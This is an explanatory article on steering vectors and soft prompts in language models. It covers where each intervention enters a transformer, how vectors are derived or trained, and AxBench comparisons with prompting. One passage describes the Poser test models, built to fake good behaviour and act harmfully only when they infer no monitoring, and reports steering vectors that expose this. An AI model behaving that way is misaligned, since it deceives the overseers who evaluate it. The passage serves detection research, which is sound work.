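# How steering vectors and soft prompts change a language model's behaviour

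## What is an implicit condition on a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People usually control a model by writing instructions into its input or by training it further, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that define the network. Steering vectors and soft prompts change what the model writes without changing the visible prompt or the weights. A steering vector is a vector that an operator adds to the model's internal activations while it generates text. A soft prompt is a sequence of learned vectors that an operator puts in the model's input where the vectors of ordinary words would normally go.

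An implicit condition is a vector that changes a language model's outputs without appearing in the visible text. The term covers both steering vectors, which are added to the model's activations, and soft prompts, which are placed in its input. The word "condition" has the same meaning here as in probability theory.

### The model as a conditional distribution

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_0, \dots, x_t)$ to each possible next token, where the bar reads "given". In the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) write the whole network as a function $g_\theta(x_0, \dots, x_m)$ with parameters $\theta$. When the network is used to predict the next token, its output is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. To produce text, a program draws a token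 from that distribution, appends it to the context and runs the network again.

The probability of a whole text is the product of these token probabilities, and *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) starts from this decomposition. Small changes to the token probabilities therefore compound. If a condition multiplies the probability of every token in a twenty-token sentence by 1.2, the sentence becomes about 38 times as likely.

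In conditional probability notation, a condition is anything written to the right of the vertical bar. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) gives a simple example, in which putting "Barack" in the context makes the model assign a much higher probability to "Obama". *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) describes prompting in general as adding information for the model to condition on. It writes this as $\Pr_\theta(Y \mid [P; X])$, where $Y$ is the output, $[P; X]$ is a prompt joined to an input, and $\theta$ is the model's fixed parameters. The notation also allows conditions that are not text. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) writes $p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z_{steer})$, where $z_{steer}$ is a vector that is added to the model's hidden states and does not correspond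 to any token.

A vector can take a word's place in a prompt because the network receives words only as vectors. The model has a table, the embedding matrix, with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The first step of the computation replaces each token with its row, and the layers above receive the rows along with information about their order. Those layers can process any other vector of the same length using the same multiplications. The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) defines soft prompts as prompts whose embeddings need not belong to natural-language words.

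Soft prompts can express at least as much as written ones, because every written prompt is a soft prompt whose vectors are rows of the embedding table. Most vectors are not rows of the table. A choice among 50,000 tokens carries at most about 16 bits, whereas a vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, though a model may not be able to use all of that capacity. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes the number of vectors needed to reach a behaviour as a proxy for the amount of information required. The proxy is coarse because a single vector can hold so many bits.

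### One forward pass through a transformer

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. Most are decoder-only, which means each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to prediction.

The pass begins with the embeddings. Each position in the text then carries a vector, which starts as the embedding and which every layer modifies by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation: 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, and 1,600 in the largest. A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In the notation of Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, layer $\ell$ computes, for the token at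 position $i$,

$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}).$$

The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each part of the layer. Elhage and colleagues also set it aside, and note that what one layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. An outside vector added to the stream therefore has the same form as a layer's output, and later layers receive both through the same stream.

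The MLP works on each position alone. Only attention moves information between positions, and it does so through several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the activation at the current token by a matrix to get a query, $q = W_Q h$, and multiplies the activation at each available position $j$ by two further matrices to get a key, $k_j = W_K h_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_V h_j$. The match between query and key fixes the weight of position $j$, and the head's result is the weighted average of the values:

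$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Suppose that only two positions are available and that their scores, the numbers inside the exponential, are 0 and 2. Exponentiation turns these into 1 and about 7.4, so the first position gets 12% of the weight and the second 88%. An output matrix $W_O$ then maps the average back to the width of the residual stream.

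Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head's computation has two parts. Queries and keys produce the attention pattern, the set of weights that determines how much each token takes from earlier positions. The value path, which they call the OV circuit, determines what content the head copies once the pattern is set. An intervention can act on either part.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation at the final position by the output matrix (also called the unembedding). This gives one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

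During generation, software stores the keys and values of all past positions so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Dathathri and colleagues point out that future predictions depend on the past only through this store. A written instruction, a soft prompt and an activation shifted ten tokens ago therefore all affect the current token in the same way, through stored keys and values.

### Where each intervention enters

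*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that can illustrate every case. The prompt is "I went up to my friend and said", and the aim is a continuation about weddings. The operator could use any of five methods to achieve this.

| Intervention | Point of entry | What it does there | What the transcript shows |
|---|---|---|---|
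| Written prompt | Before the embedding step | Adds positions that hold ordinary tokens | The words of the prompt |
| Soft prompt | Between the embedding step and the first layer | Adds positions that hold learned vectors | No words, at most placeholder symbols |
| Prefix | Attention, at every layer | Adds learned keys and values | Nothing |
| Steering vector | The residual stream, often at one layer | Shifts the activations of existing positions | Nothing |
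| Weight change | The matrices of the network | Changes the computation for every token | Nothing |

With a written prompt, the operator puts words such as "Talk about weddings" before the text. The model looks up each prompt token's vector in the embedding matrix and passes it through every layer, producing keys and values that later tokens attend to.

The vectors in a soft prompt are learned directly instead of being looked up in the embedding table. Lester and colleagues place $p$ of them before the $n$ embedded input tokens, so the first layer receives a matrix $[P_e; X_e]$ with $p + n$ rows. For T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, five such vectors contain 20,480 numbers. The new rows are new positions, so they take some of the attention weight from the real text. If we add a soft-prompt vector to the two positions in the example above and its key also scores 2, the weights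 become 6%, 47% and 47%.

A prefix is closely related to a soft prompt. Li and Liang learn the keys and values of the extra positions directly at every layer, so the network doesn't compute them. In a decoder-only model, a soft prompt at the front of the text amounts to a constrained prefix. The words after it can't affect it, so its keys and values are the same for every input, but the frozen layers must be able to compute them from some set of input vectors. A prefix doesn't have this constraint, and Li and Liang accordingly rank it as more expressive. In T5, the soft prompt's internal representations can adapt to each input, because the encoder lets every position attend to every other. Lester and colleagues consider this an advantage of their method.

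Steering modifies the token representations already present, whereas prompting adds new ones (Zhu and Zhu). It replaces an activation $h$ with $h + c\,v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and the steering coefficient $c$ sets the strength and sign of the push. Because keys and values are linear in the activation (normalisation aside), the next layer's key at that position shifts by $c\,W_K v$ and its value by $c\,W_V v$. The shift in the key may change how much attention the position receives, and the shift in the value changes the content it passes on. If the first position's score in the example rises from 0 to 2, the two positions receive equal weight. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions and with the rest of the context held fixed, some shift of one existing token gives exactly the same attention output as adding a prompt token. Their proof covers a single layer, and they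 leave open whether the equivalence holds across a whole model.

A steering vector's effect depends heavily on the layer where it is added. Subramani and colleagues searched for vectors that would make the smallest GPT-2 reproduce a given sentence, and scored the result with BLEU, a measure of word overlap that reaches 100 for a perfect copy. Vectors added at every step after the attention part of layer 6 (of 12) scored 100. The score fell to 34 at the embedding layer and to below 7 just before the output matrix. A constant vector just before the output matrix adds to each word's logit its own fixed amount at every step, so it can favour certain words but cannot put them in order, which would explain the low score there. A vector added at layer 6 only at the first step still scored 99.8, because the stored keys and values and the words already written carried its effect to later steps.

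Weight changes are at the limit of what counts as an implicit condition. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats a part of the network as a map $Wh + b$, where $h$ is the input activation, $W$ is a matrix and $b$ is a constant bias. Fine-tuning changes both $W$ and $b$. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters, adds the product of two thin matrices to $W$. Steering changes only $b$. So a weight change $\Delta W$ shifts the output by $\Delta W h$, which differs from token to token, while a plain steering vector shifts every activation it is added to by the same amount.

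The boundary between implicit conditions and weight changes is less sharp than this suggests. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) allows the steering update to depend on $h$ as well, and an engineer who wanted the same steering vector at every token could save it in the model file as a bias. In practice, an implicit condition differs in that it stays separate and can be removed to restore the original model, for example by setting the steering coefficient to zero. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) use reversibility as one criterion for comparing adaptation methods, and note that fine-tuning is hard to undo while methods that leave the weights unchanged are easy to undo.

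The last four rows of the table look much alike to someone who reads only the transcript. Turner and colleagues report a steered continuation in which the speaker announces a talk about an episode of a wedding show, and the transcript would contain only the eight words of the prompt and that announcement. A reader may find the persistent topic suspicious, but the text doesn't show what caused it. Even if the transcript included placeholder symbols for a soft prompt, they would look the same whatever vectors they represented. A company can also withhold a written system prompt from its users, but anyone with the full log can read it because it is still text. Implicit conditions require deeper access to the model. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* points out that training a soft prompt requires access to both the parameters and the input embeddings, which an ordinary user of a deployed model does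 not have.

### Origins

Ostermann and colleagues trace the idea of controlling text from inside a network to work on image generators and to the "sentiment neuron" of 2017, a single unit whose value researchers could fix to push generated text towards a sentiment. In 2019 Dathathri and colleagues brought gradient-based control to a transformer. At each generation step they used a small classifier for the desired topic or sentiment to compute how to change the stored keys and values, and repeated the update three to ten times before drawing the next token. In January 2021 Li and Liang did the optimisation before use, learning one prefix per task for GPT-2 and BART, and in April Lester and colleagues learned only vectors at the input. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues gave the name "steering vectors" to vectors added to the hidden states of a frozen model, though each new sentence needed its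 own run of gradient descent. Turner and colleagues removed the optimisation in 2023. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one set of activations from the other.

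## How is a steering vector made and applied?

Activation addition is the simplest of several ways to make a steering vector. Nearly all of them end in the same update, in which the steering coefficient $\alpha$ multiplies the steering vector $s$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha s.$$

An operator can compute the steering vector $s$ from contrasting texts, train it by gradient descent, or take it from a dictionary of directions that a second network has learned.

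A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model's activations have only two entries. Two texts that show the wanted behaviour produce the activations $(2,1)$ and $(4,1)$, whose mean is $(3,1)$. Two texts without it produce $(0,1)$ and $(2,3)$, whose mean is $(1,2)$. The difference in means is $s = (2,-1)$. If a new text produces $h = (1,1)$ and the operator sets $\alpha = 0.5$, the update gives

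$$(1,1) + 0.5\,(2,-1) = (2,\,0.5).$$

Suppose the vocabulary has two words, with output vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and no further layers follow. Before steering, both logits are 1 and each word has probability 0.50. After steering, the logits are 2 and 0.5, and the first word's probability rises to $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{0.5}) \approx 0.82$. With $\alpha = -0.5$, it would fall to 0.18. In a real model, the shifted activation usually passes through more layers before it reaches the output matrix, so the effect on the logits is less simple.

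### Vectors from contrasting texts

Activation addition needs only one pair of prompts. Turner and colleagues pad the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, then subtract the activations position by position at one layer. They multiply the resulting short sequence of vectors by the coefficient and add it to the activations at the first positions of the user's prompt. They made a wedding vector by contrasting the word "weddings" with a single space. At the best layer of the largest GPT-2, the steered model talked about weddings in over 90% of cases, compared with about 2% without steering.

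Subtracting the activations for a single pair of prompts takes little compute, but the result keeps every difference between the prompts, including accidental ones. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of accidental differences. Contrastive activation addition, a method by Panickssery and colleagues, averages over pairs of texts that each join a prompt to an answer. In each pair, the positive answer shows the behaviour and the negative one doesn't. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes the resulting vector as a learned bias on the residual stream, and studies it on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

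When the two sets are the same size, the average of the paired differences equals the difference in means. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, write it for layer $\ell$ and token position $i$ as

$$s_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{t \in D_+} h_i^{(\ell)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{t \in D_-} h_i^{(\ell)}(t),$$

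where $D_+$ and $D_-$ are the two sets of texts. The formula gives one candidate for every layer and position. Researchers then choose among the candidates, either by looking at which one steers best or by a statistic such as the similarity between candidates.

The difference in means points in the direction that best separates the two sets under Fisher's discriminant analysis if the activations within each set scatter equally in all directions. They don't in the two-entry example, where the best direction is $(3,-4)$ rather than $(2,-1)$. The difference in means also misses any contrast that leaves the averages equal. If the positive activations lie at $-1$ and $1$ along some direction and the negative ones both lie at 0, the vector has no component along that direction. Pham and colleagues try to recover such signals by mapping the activations through a random nonlinear function into a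 larger space, subtracting the means there, and mapping the shifted activation back.

Averaging cannot remove a difference that every pair shares. The training data of *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), illustrates the problem. Each positive text contains a given concept, while one pool of negative texts serves many concepts. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) computed a difference in means for each concept from 48 positive and 48 negative responses. Vectors for different concepts in the same genre (text, code or mathematics) had a median cosine similarity of 0.73, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The vectors therefore shared a large component unrelated to any particular concept. Some of this component may come from authorship, since OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote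 the positive responses in the original data and the model under test wrote the negative ones.

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. Wu, Arora and colleagues apply it to only the positive activations, after subtracting their mean. In the two-entry example, the positive activations differ only in their first entry, so the first principal component is $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$. A variant called linear artificial tomography pairs activations at random, takes the difference within each pair, scales each difference to length one, and finds the first principal component of the scaled differences.

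A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies an activation by a learned vector and uses the result to predict whether a behaviour or concept is present. An operator can also use the learned vector for steering. Inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues published in 2023, trains probes on the outputs of individual attention heads and shifts the outputs of the heads whose probes predict best. According to Turner and colleagues, this method needs dozens of examples, whereas activation addition needs two.

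### Which activations to use

All these calculations start from recorded activations, and papers often mention the choice of which activations to record only as a detail of the set-up. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this choice matters, using three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. The target behaviours included mentioning a topic such as coffee, writing in an emoji-heavy style, refusing, and giving readable nonsense.

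The study compared three kinds of source text for each behaviour: the instruction and a question, the same text with an answer that showed the behaviour, and the answer alone. It recorded either the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens. A second model judged each steered response, which counted as a success only if it showed the behaviour and remained readable. The success rates below are averaged over models and tasks.

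| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

On average, the best vector for emoji came from the last token before the answer. The answers alone produced the worst vector, even though they contained the emoji. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering works mainly through activations that prepare a behaviour, and much less through those that record it. On Qwen, however, the prompt with its answer did slightly better than the last token before the answer (0.527 against 0.506).

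They explain the good results of some answer-based vectors the same way, since a model partway through an emoji-heavy answer is also preparing the next emoji. Tasks such as giving the antonym of "big" separate the two possibilities, because the model has nothing left to prepare once it has written "small". On these tasks, vectors recorded before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over text that included it. When the researchers removed the component along the preparatory direction from vectors made from prompts with answers, success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points.

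The activation just before an answer also reflects the chat format and the particular question. To remove these influences, Ye and colleagues run the model again on the same final question and opening words, without the instruction or examples that call for the behaviour, and subtract the second activation from the first. They call this tail subtraction. On Gemma, steering succeeded 29% of the time with averages of the positive activations alone, 60% with ordinary contrasts against negative examples, and 86% with tail subtraction. The three methods ranked in the same order on the other two models.

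Each of these scores is the best over a grid of layers and strengths, so it may overstate how well a single setting chosen in advance would perform. When the team chose the settings on separate questions, the last token of the prompt still scored higher than the averaged answer. The phrasing of the source texts may matter less than the position. Braun compared seven kinds of training prompt and found that the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well overall.

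### Vectors trained by gradient descent

An operator can also start from a random vector and adjust it until the model produces the desired text. For a prompt $x$ and a target response $y$, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\; h \leftarrow h + \alpha s).$$

Subramani and colleagues used this kind of objective to train vectors that make a model reproduce individual sentences. Training on many responses that share a concept produces a vector for that concept instead.

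Preference training uses a pair of responses to the same prompt: $y^c$, which shows the behaviour, and $y$, which doesn't. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, describe a version by Cao and colleagues called bi-directional preference optimisation. With $p_s$ for the steered model and $p$ for the original, it computes

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_s(y^c \mid x)}{p(y^c \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_s(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

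and maximises $\log \sigma(\alpha\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a constant, and the procedure draws $\alpha$ at random between $-1$ and $1$. If $\alpha$ is positive, training makes the steered response relatively more likely. If it is negative, the vector enters with the opposite sign and training favours the ordinary response. One vector thus learns to work in both directions.

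The ratios in $\Delta$ penalise departures from the original model. Wu, Yu and colleagues think this is a mistake when the target text is strange. For example, the original model is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge when answering a programming question, so such an answer is hard to produce with a vector that stays close to that model. Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), removes the ratios, adjusts for the length of each response, and gives extra weight to the steered response when it is unlikely under the original model.

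A steering vector can be trained on a single prompt, as the research post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes. Promotion steering raises the probability of a chosen continuation, suppression steering lowers it, and mixed steering raises the probability of one continuation while lowering that of another. Single-prompt training is meant for developers who suspect that a model sometimes misbehaves but don't have the examples of that behaviour that contrastive methods need.

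One test used Poser, a collection of models that Clymer and colleagues had built to fake good behaviour. In role-play scenarios, these models choose a harmful action only when the text implies that nobody is monitoring them. The researchers trained each vector on a single prompt where one such model behaved well. Adding the best of several vectors changed the model's choice to the harmful one on 93.4% of the prompts where it had behaved well, and subtracting it changed the choice to the harmless one on 83.4% of those where it hadn't. Clymer and colleagues had tried contrastive activation addition under the same restriction on data, but their vector produced harmful choices whether they added or subtracted it. Results varied with the training example, both here and in tests on refusal, and the post suggests checking each vector on a few validation prompts.

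Another test shows how narrowly a vector's target can be defined. If someone starts Gemma-2-2B's answer with the claim that Einstein is best known as a musician, the model tends to continue with "Just kidding!" and correct itself. Vectors made from a single example removed such phrases from every continuation, but the model still switched to the true facts, without comment.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

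A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, $z(h)$, and its decoder adds up the feature directions in those proportions. Researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance, but they have to work out afterwards what each feature means, usually by giving another language model texts on which the feature is active.

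The simplest use is to take a feature's decoder direction $d_f$ as the steering vector. Clamping is an alternative that sets the feature's activity to a fixed value $\alpha$ and leaves everything else alone. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use clamping and keep the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, so their procedure simplifies to

$$h \leftarrow h + (\alpha - z_f(h))\,d_f.$$

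This is an addition whose coefficient depends on the token. The coefficient is large where the feature is absent and negative where the feature is already more active than $\alpha$.

An autoencoder's dictionary of features may not contain the concept an operator wants. Paulo and Belrose, cited in the post on single-example vectors, trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points and got different features.

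### Layer, position and strength

Turner and colleagues generally recommend adding the vector at the middle layers, though their wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2's 48. In *AxBench*, difference-in-means vectors did better at the earlier of two layers in both models tested. A plausible reason is that vectors added later leave fewer layers to process the change.

Methods differ in which token positions they steer. Activation addition affects the first few positions, and inference-time intervention affects all of them. Ye and colleagues steer only while the model generates its answer. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) steer only a few tokens of the prompt.

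The size of the push depends on the vector's length as well as the coefficient. In the two-entry example, $s$ has length 2.24. If the operator first scales it to length one, the same push needs a coefficient of 1.12 instead of 0.5. Scaling vectors to length one makes their coefficients easier to compare. For most methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues scale the vector this way, then set the coefficient to a chosen factor times the concept's highest detection score on a reference dataset.

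A unit-length vector usually needs a large coefficient. An activation with $n$ entries of size around 1 has length $\sqrt{n}$, or about 45 in a model of width 2,000, so a shift of length 1 hardly changes it. But if the coefficient is too large, the model stops following the instruction. Operators usually search for a value in between, which Bao and colleagues point out can take hundreds of sampled responses for every vector. Bao and colleagues instead train the coefficient together with the direction. They make the coefficient's starting size and learning rate proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, and those of the direction's entries proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The operator then has to tune these settings only once for a given layer of a model.

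To suppress a behaviour, the operator can use a negative coefficient or project the direction out. Projection removes exactly the part of the activation that lies along $s$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{h^\top s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\, s.$$

For $h = (1,1)$ and $s = (2,-1)$, the product $h^\top s$ is 1 and $\lVert s\rVert^2$ is 5, so projection subtracts $s/5$ from $h$. This gives $(0.6, 1.2)$, which has no component along $s$. For $h = (4,1)$ the product is 7, so projection removes seven times as much. Subtraction with a fixed coefficient removes the same amount in both cases, which may be too much for one and too little for the other. Projection has no strength to tune, but it can only bring the component to zero, so it cannot push the model towards the opposite behaviour. When RePS trains for suppression, it projects only if $h^\top s$ is positive, so it does not change activations that already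 point away from the concept.

### Steering against prompting on AxBench

Early comparisons of activation addition with other methods gave mixed results. When Turner and colleagues tried to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model continue positive film reviews in a negative tone, activation addition succeeded in 40% of cases and a written prompt in 27%. But the steered text was much less fluent, and several other control methods did better than both.

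*AxBench* compares methods on a larger scale. Wu, Arora and colleagues took concept descriptions from published lists of autoencoder features, 500 for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept came with 144 training examples, half of them positive. The goal was for the steered model to follow ordinary instructions while bringing the concept into its answers, for example by mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge.

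A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0, so a model that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" scores 0. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the one that scored best on five of ten instructions, and reported its score on the other five. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt that asked for the concept.

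They also measured how well each method detects a concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes activations at prompt tokens) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
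| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained on target text | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Prompting scored highest by a wide margin. The best single-vector method was the benchmark's own ReFT-r1, which jointly trains one direction to detect a concept and steer towards it. It came close to prompting on the smaller model (0.633 against 0.698 at the earlier layer) but not on the larger one (0.630 against 1.075), because the larger model followed written prompts much better than the smaller one did without responding any better to the vectors.

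A vector that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer the model towards it well. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst steering vectors. Choosing the autoencoder feature that best detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. Ye and colleagues likewise found that activations can contain information about a behaviour without being a good way to produce it.

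The last row of the table is weak evidence about gradient training in general. Bao and colleagues report that the earlier practice of keeping the coefficient at 1 during training fails to produce effective vectors. RePS varies the coefficient during training. Wu, Yu and colleagues report that it outperforms existing steering methods trained on target text, on Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. It substantially narrows the gap to prompting but doesn't close it. Bao and colleagues report further gains on the benchmark from their jointly trained vectors, and *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains the intervention to mimic a prompt.

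Better labels improved the autoencoder results. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches, and chose a separate strength for each feature. On Gemma-2-9B, features from several of the forums then scored about as well as the benchmark's LoRA figure, though still below prompting. Part of the gain comes from an easier test, because the concepts were simpler than the original ones and the prompts scored higher on them too. The gap between the concept ratings for features and prompts also narrowed, which suggests that poor labels had lowered the features' earlier scores.

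Another comparison with fine-tuning also found only a small gap. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a "shift adapter" and a LoRA for each of 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B. The shift adapters scored 0.867 and the LoRAs 0.914, a statistically significant difference. These scores are not comparable with those in the table, because the study used different instructions and shorter answers.

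The benchmark's scoring also affects the ranking. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) added a minimum for the fluency and instruction ratings. Scores dropped sharply once the minimum passed 1.2 out of 2, and the methods with the strongest steering effects lost the most. The problem with a strict minimum is that it excludes different concepts for different methods, so the comparison has to rely on those that remain.

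A common argument for steering vectors is that they use few computing resources, but Wu (2025), first author of *AxBench*, considers it weak in *On representation steering*. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens, Wu estimates that a 100-token steering prompt takes about 2.5% of the memory for stored keys and values, while a vector takes the equivalent of 0.02%. The vector therefore saves only a little memory, and the saving becomes a smaller share of the total as contexts get longer.

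A better argument for steering is that *AxBench* tests something prompts are good at. Its models had been trained to follow instructions, and every concept has a description short enough to include in a prompt. The post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* accepts that prompting works better in ordinary use, and mentions a Google DeepMind report in which trained vectors no longer beat prompts at making Gemini 1.5 more truthful. It argues that vectors matter for models that would ignore or evade a written instruction. Poser tests such models, but researchers fine-tuned them to misbehave in a known way.

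## How does a steering vector change what the model writes?

A steering vector added to the residual stream can affect the next word by four routes: straight to the output matrix, through the MLPs, through the values that attention copies, and through the queries and keys that set the attention pattern. Researchers can block these routes one at a time. In the behaviours they have traced so far, queries and keys carry only a small part of the effect.

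### Four routes through the model

A steering vector affects word choice most simply through the output matrix. If $u_w$ is the output vector of word $w$, adding $\alpha s$ to the final activation raises that word's logit by $\alpha\,u_w^\top s$ at every step, ignoring normalisation.

An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix. Because of the nonlinear step, the same steering vector can affect tokens differently depending on the text. For example, suppose a hidden unit outputs $\max(0, w^\top h)$, where $w$ holds the unit's weights, and steering raises $w^\top h$ by 2. A token with a value of $-1$ moves to 1, which switches the unit on, but a token with a value of $-5$ moves only to $-3$, so the unit stays off.

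Adding the steering vector at every position shifts every value in an attention head by $\alpha W_V s$. Because the attention weights sum to one, the weighted average of the values shifts by the same amount whatever the weights are. The head then multiplies this shift by its matrix $W_O$ and adds $\alpha W_O W_V s$ to the stream, which is in effect a second steering vector.

The vector also shifts queries and keys. The score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ becomes

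$$q_i^\top k_j \;+\; \alpha\,q_i^\top W_K s \;+\; \alpha\,(W_Q s)^\top k_j \;+\; \alpha^2 (W_Q s)^\top W_K s.$$

Adding the same amount to the score for every $j$ does not change the softmax, so the second and fourth terms have no effect if the operator steers every position. Only the third term can redirect attention, by favouring some keys over others. The cancellation is approximate in real models, which also normalise each token and encode its position in the score. When every position is steered, the vector's change to the keys therefore has little effect on the attention pattern, whatever the model has learned.

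### What normalisation does to the push

The equations above leave out layer normalisation. Gemma, Llama and Qwen models use a version called RMSNorm, which divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries, $r$, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$. For a steered activation with $n$ entries,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h+\alpha s) = \frac{\gamma\odot h}{r} + \frac{\alpha\,\gamma\odot s}{r}, \qquad r=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(h_k+\alpha s_k)^2},$$

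where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The vector's contribution is divided by $r$, and so is everything the activation held before.

In the earlier example, with $h=(1,1)$, $s=(2,-1)$, $\alpha=0.5$ and the gains set to 1, the steered activation is $(2,0.5)$ and $r$ is 1.46. The next block therefore receives $(1.37,0.34)$, where without steering it would have received $(1,1)$. If the original activation were ten times as long, $(10,10)$, adding the same $\alpha s$ would give $(11,9.5)$. The block would then receive $(1.07,0.92)$, which is much closer to its unsteered input of $(1,1)$. As $\alpha$ grows, the block's input approaches the normalised steering vector, $(1.26,-0.63)$, and the original activation's contribution approaches zero.

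So a coefficient has no fixed meaning across layers or models. *Angular Steering* (2025) notes that activations tend to get longer from layer to layer as each layer adds to the stream, and *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that they also get longer as models get larger. Both this paper and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* therefore set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length:

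$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{s}{\lVert s\rVert}.$$

If $s$ is at right angles to $h$, a strength of 0.1 turns the activation by about 6 degrees and a strength of 1 turns it by 45.

Adding a vector usually changes the activation's length as well as its direction. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, and found that these concepts were encoded almost entirely in the activation's direction. Probes given activations scaled to length one did about as well as probes given the raw activations, while probes given only the length did little better than guessing.

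Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations towards a concept until their cosine similarity with its vector reached 0.7, then varied their length. Making them 20% longer had little effect on the concept but improved fluency, reducing perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by a factor of up to 1.8. They suggest that the extra length leaves room for other information. Normalisation gives the next block the same input at either length, so the benefit must come from the activation's size relative to what later layers add to it. The same addition changes a longer activation proportionally less.

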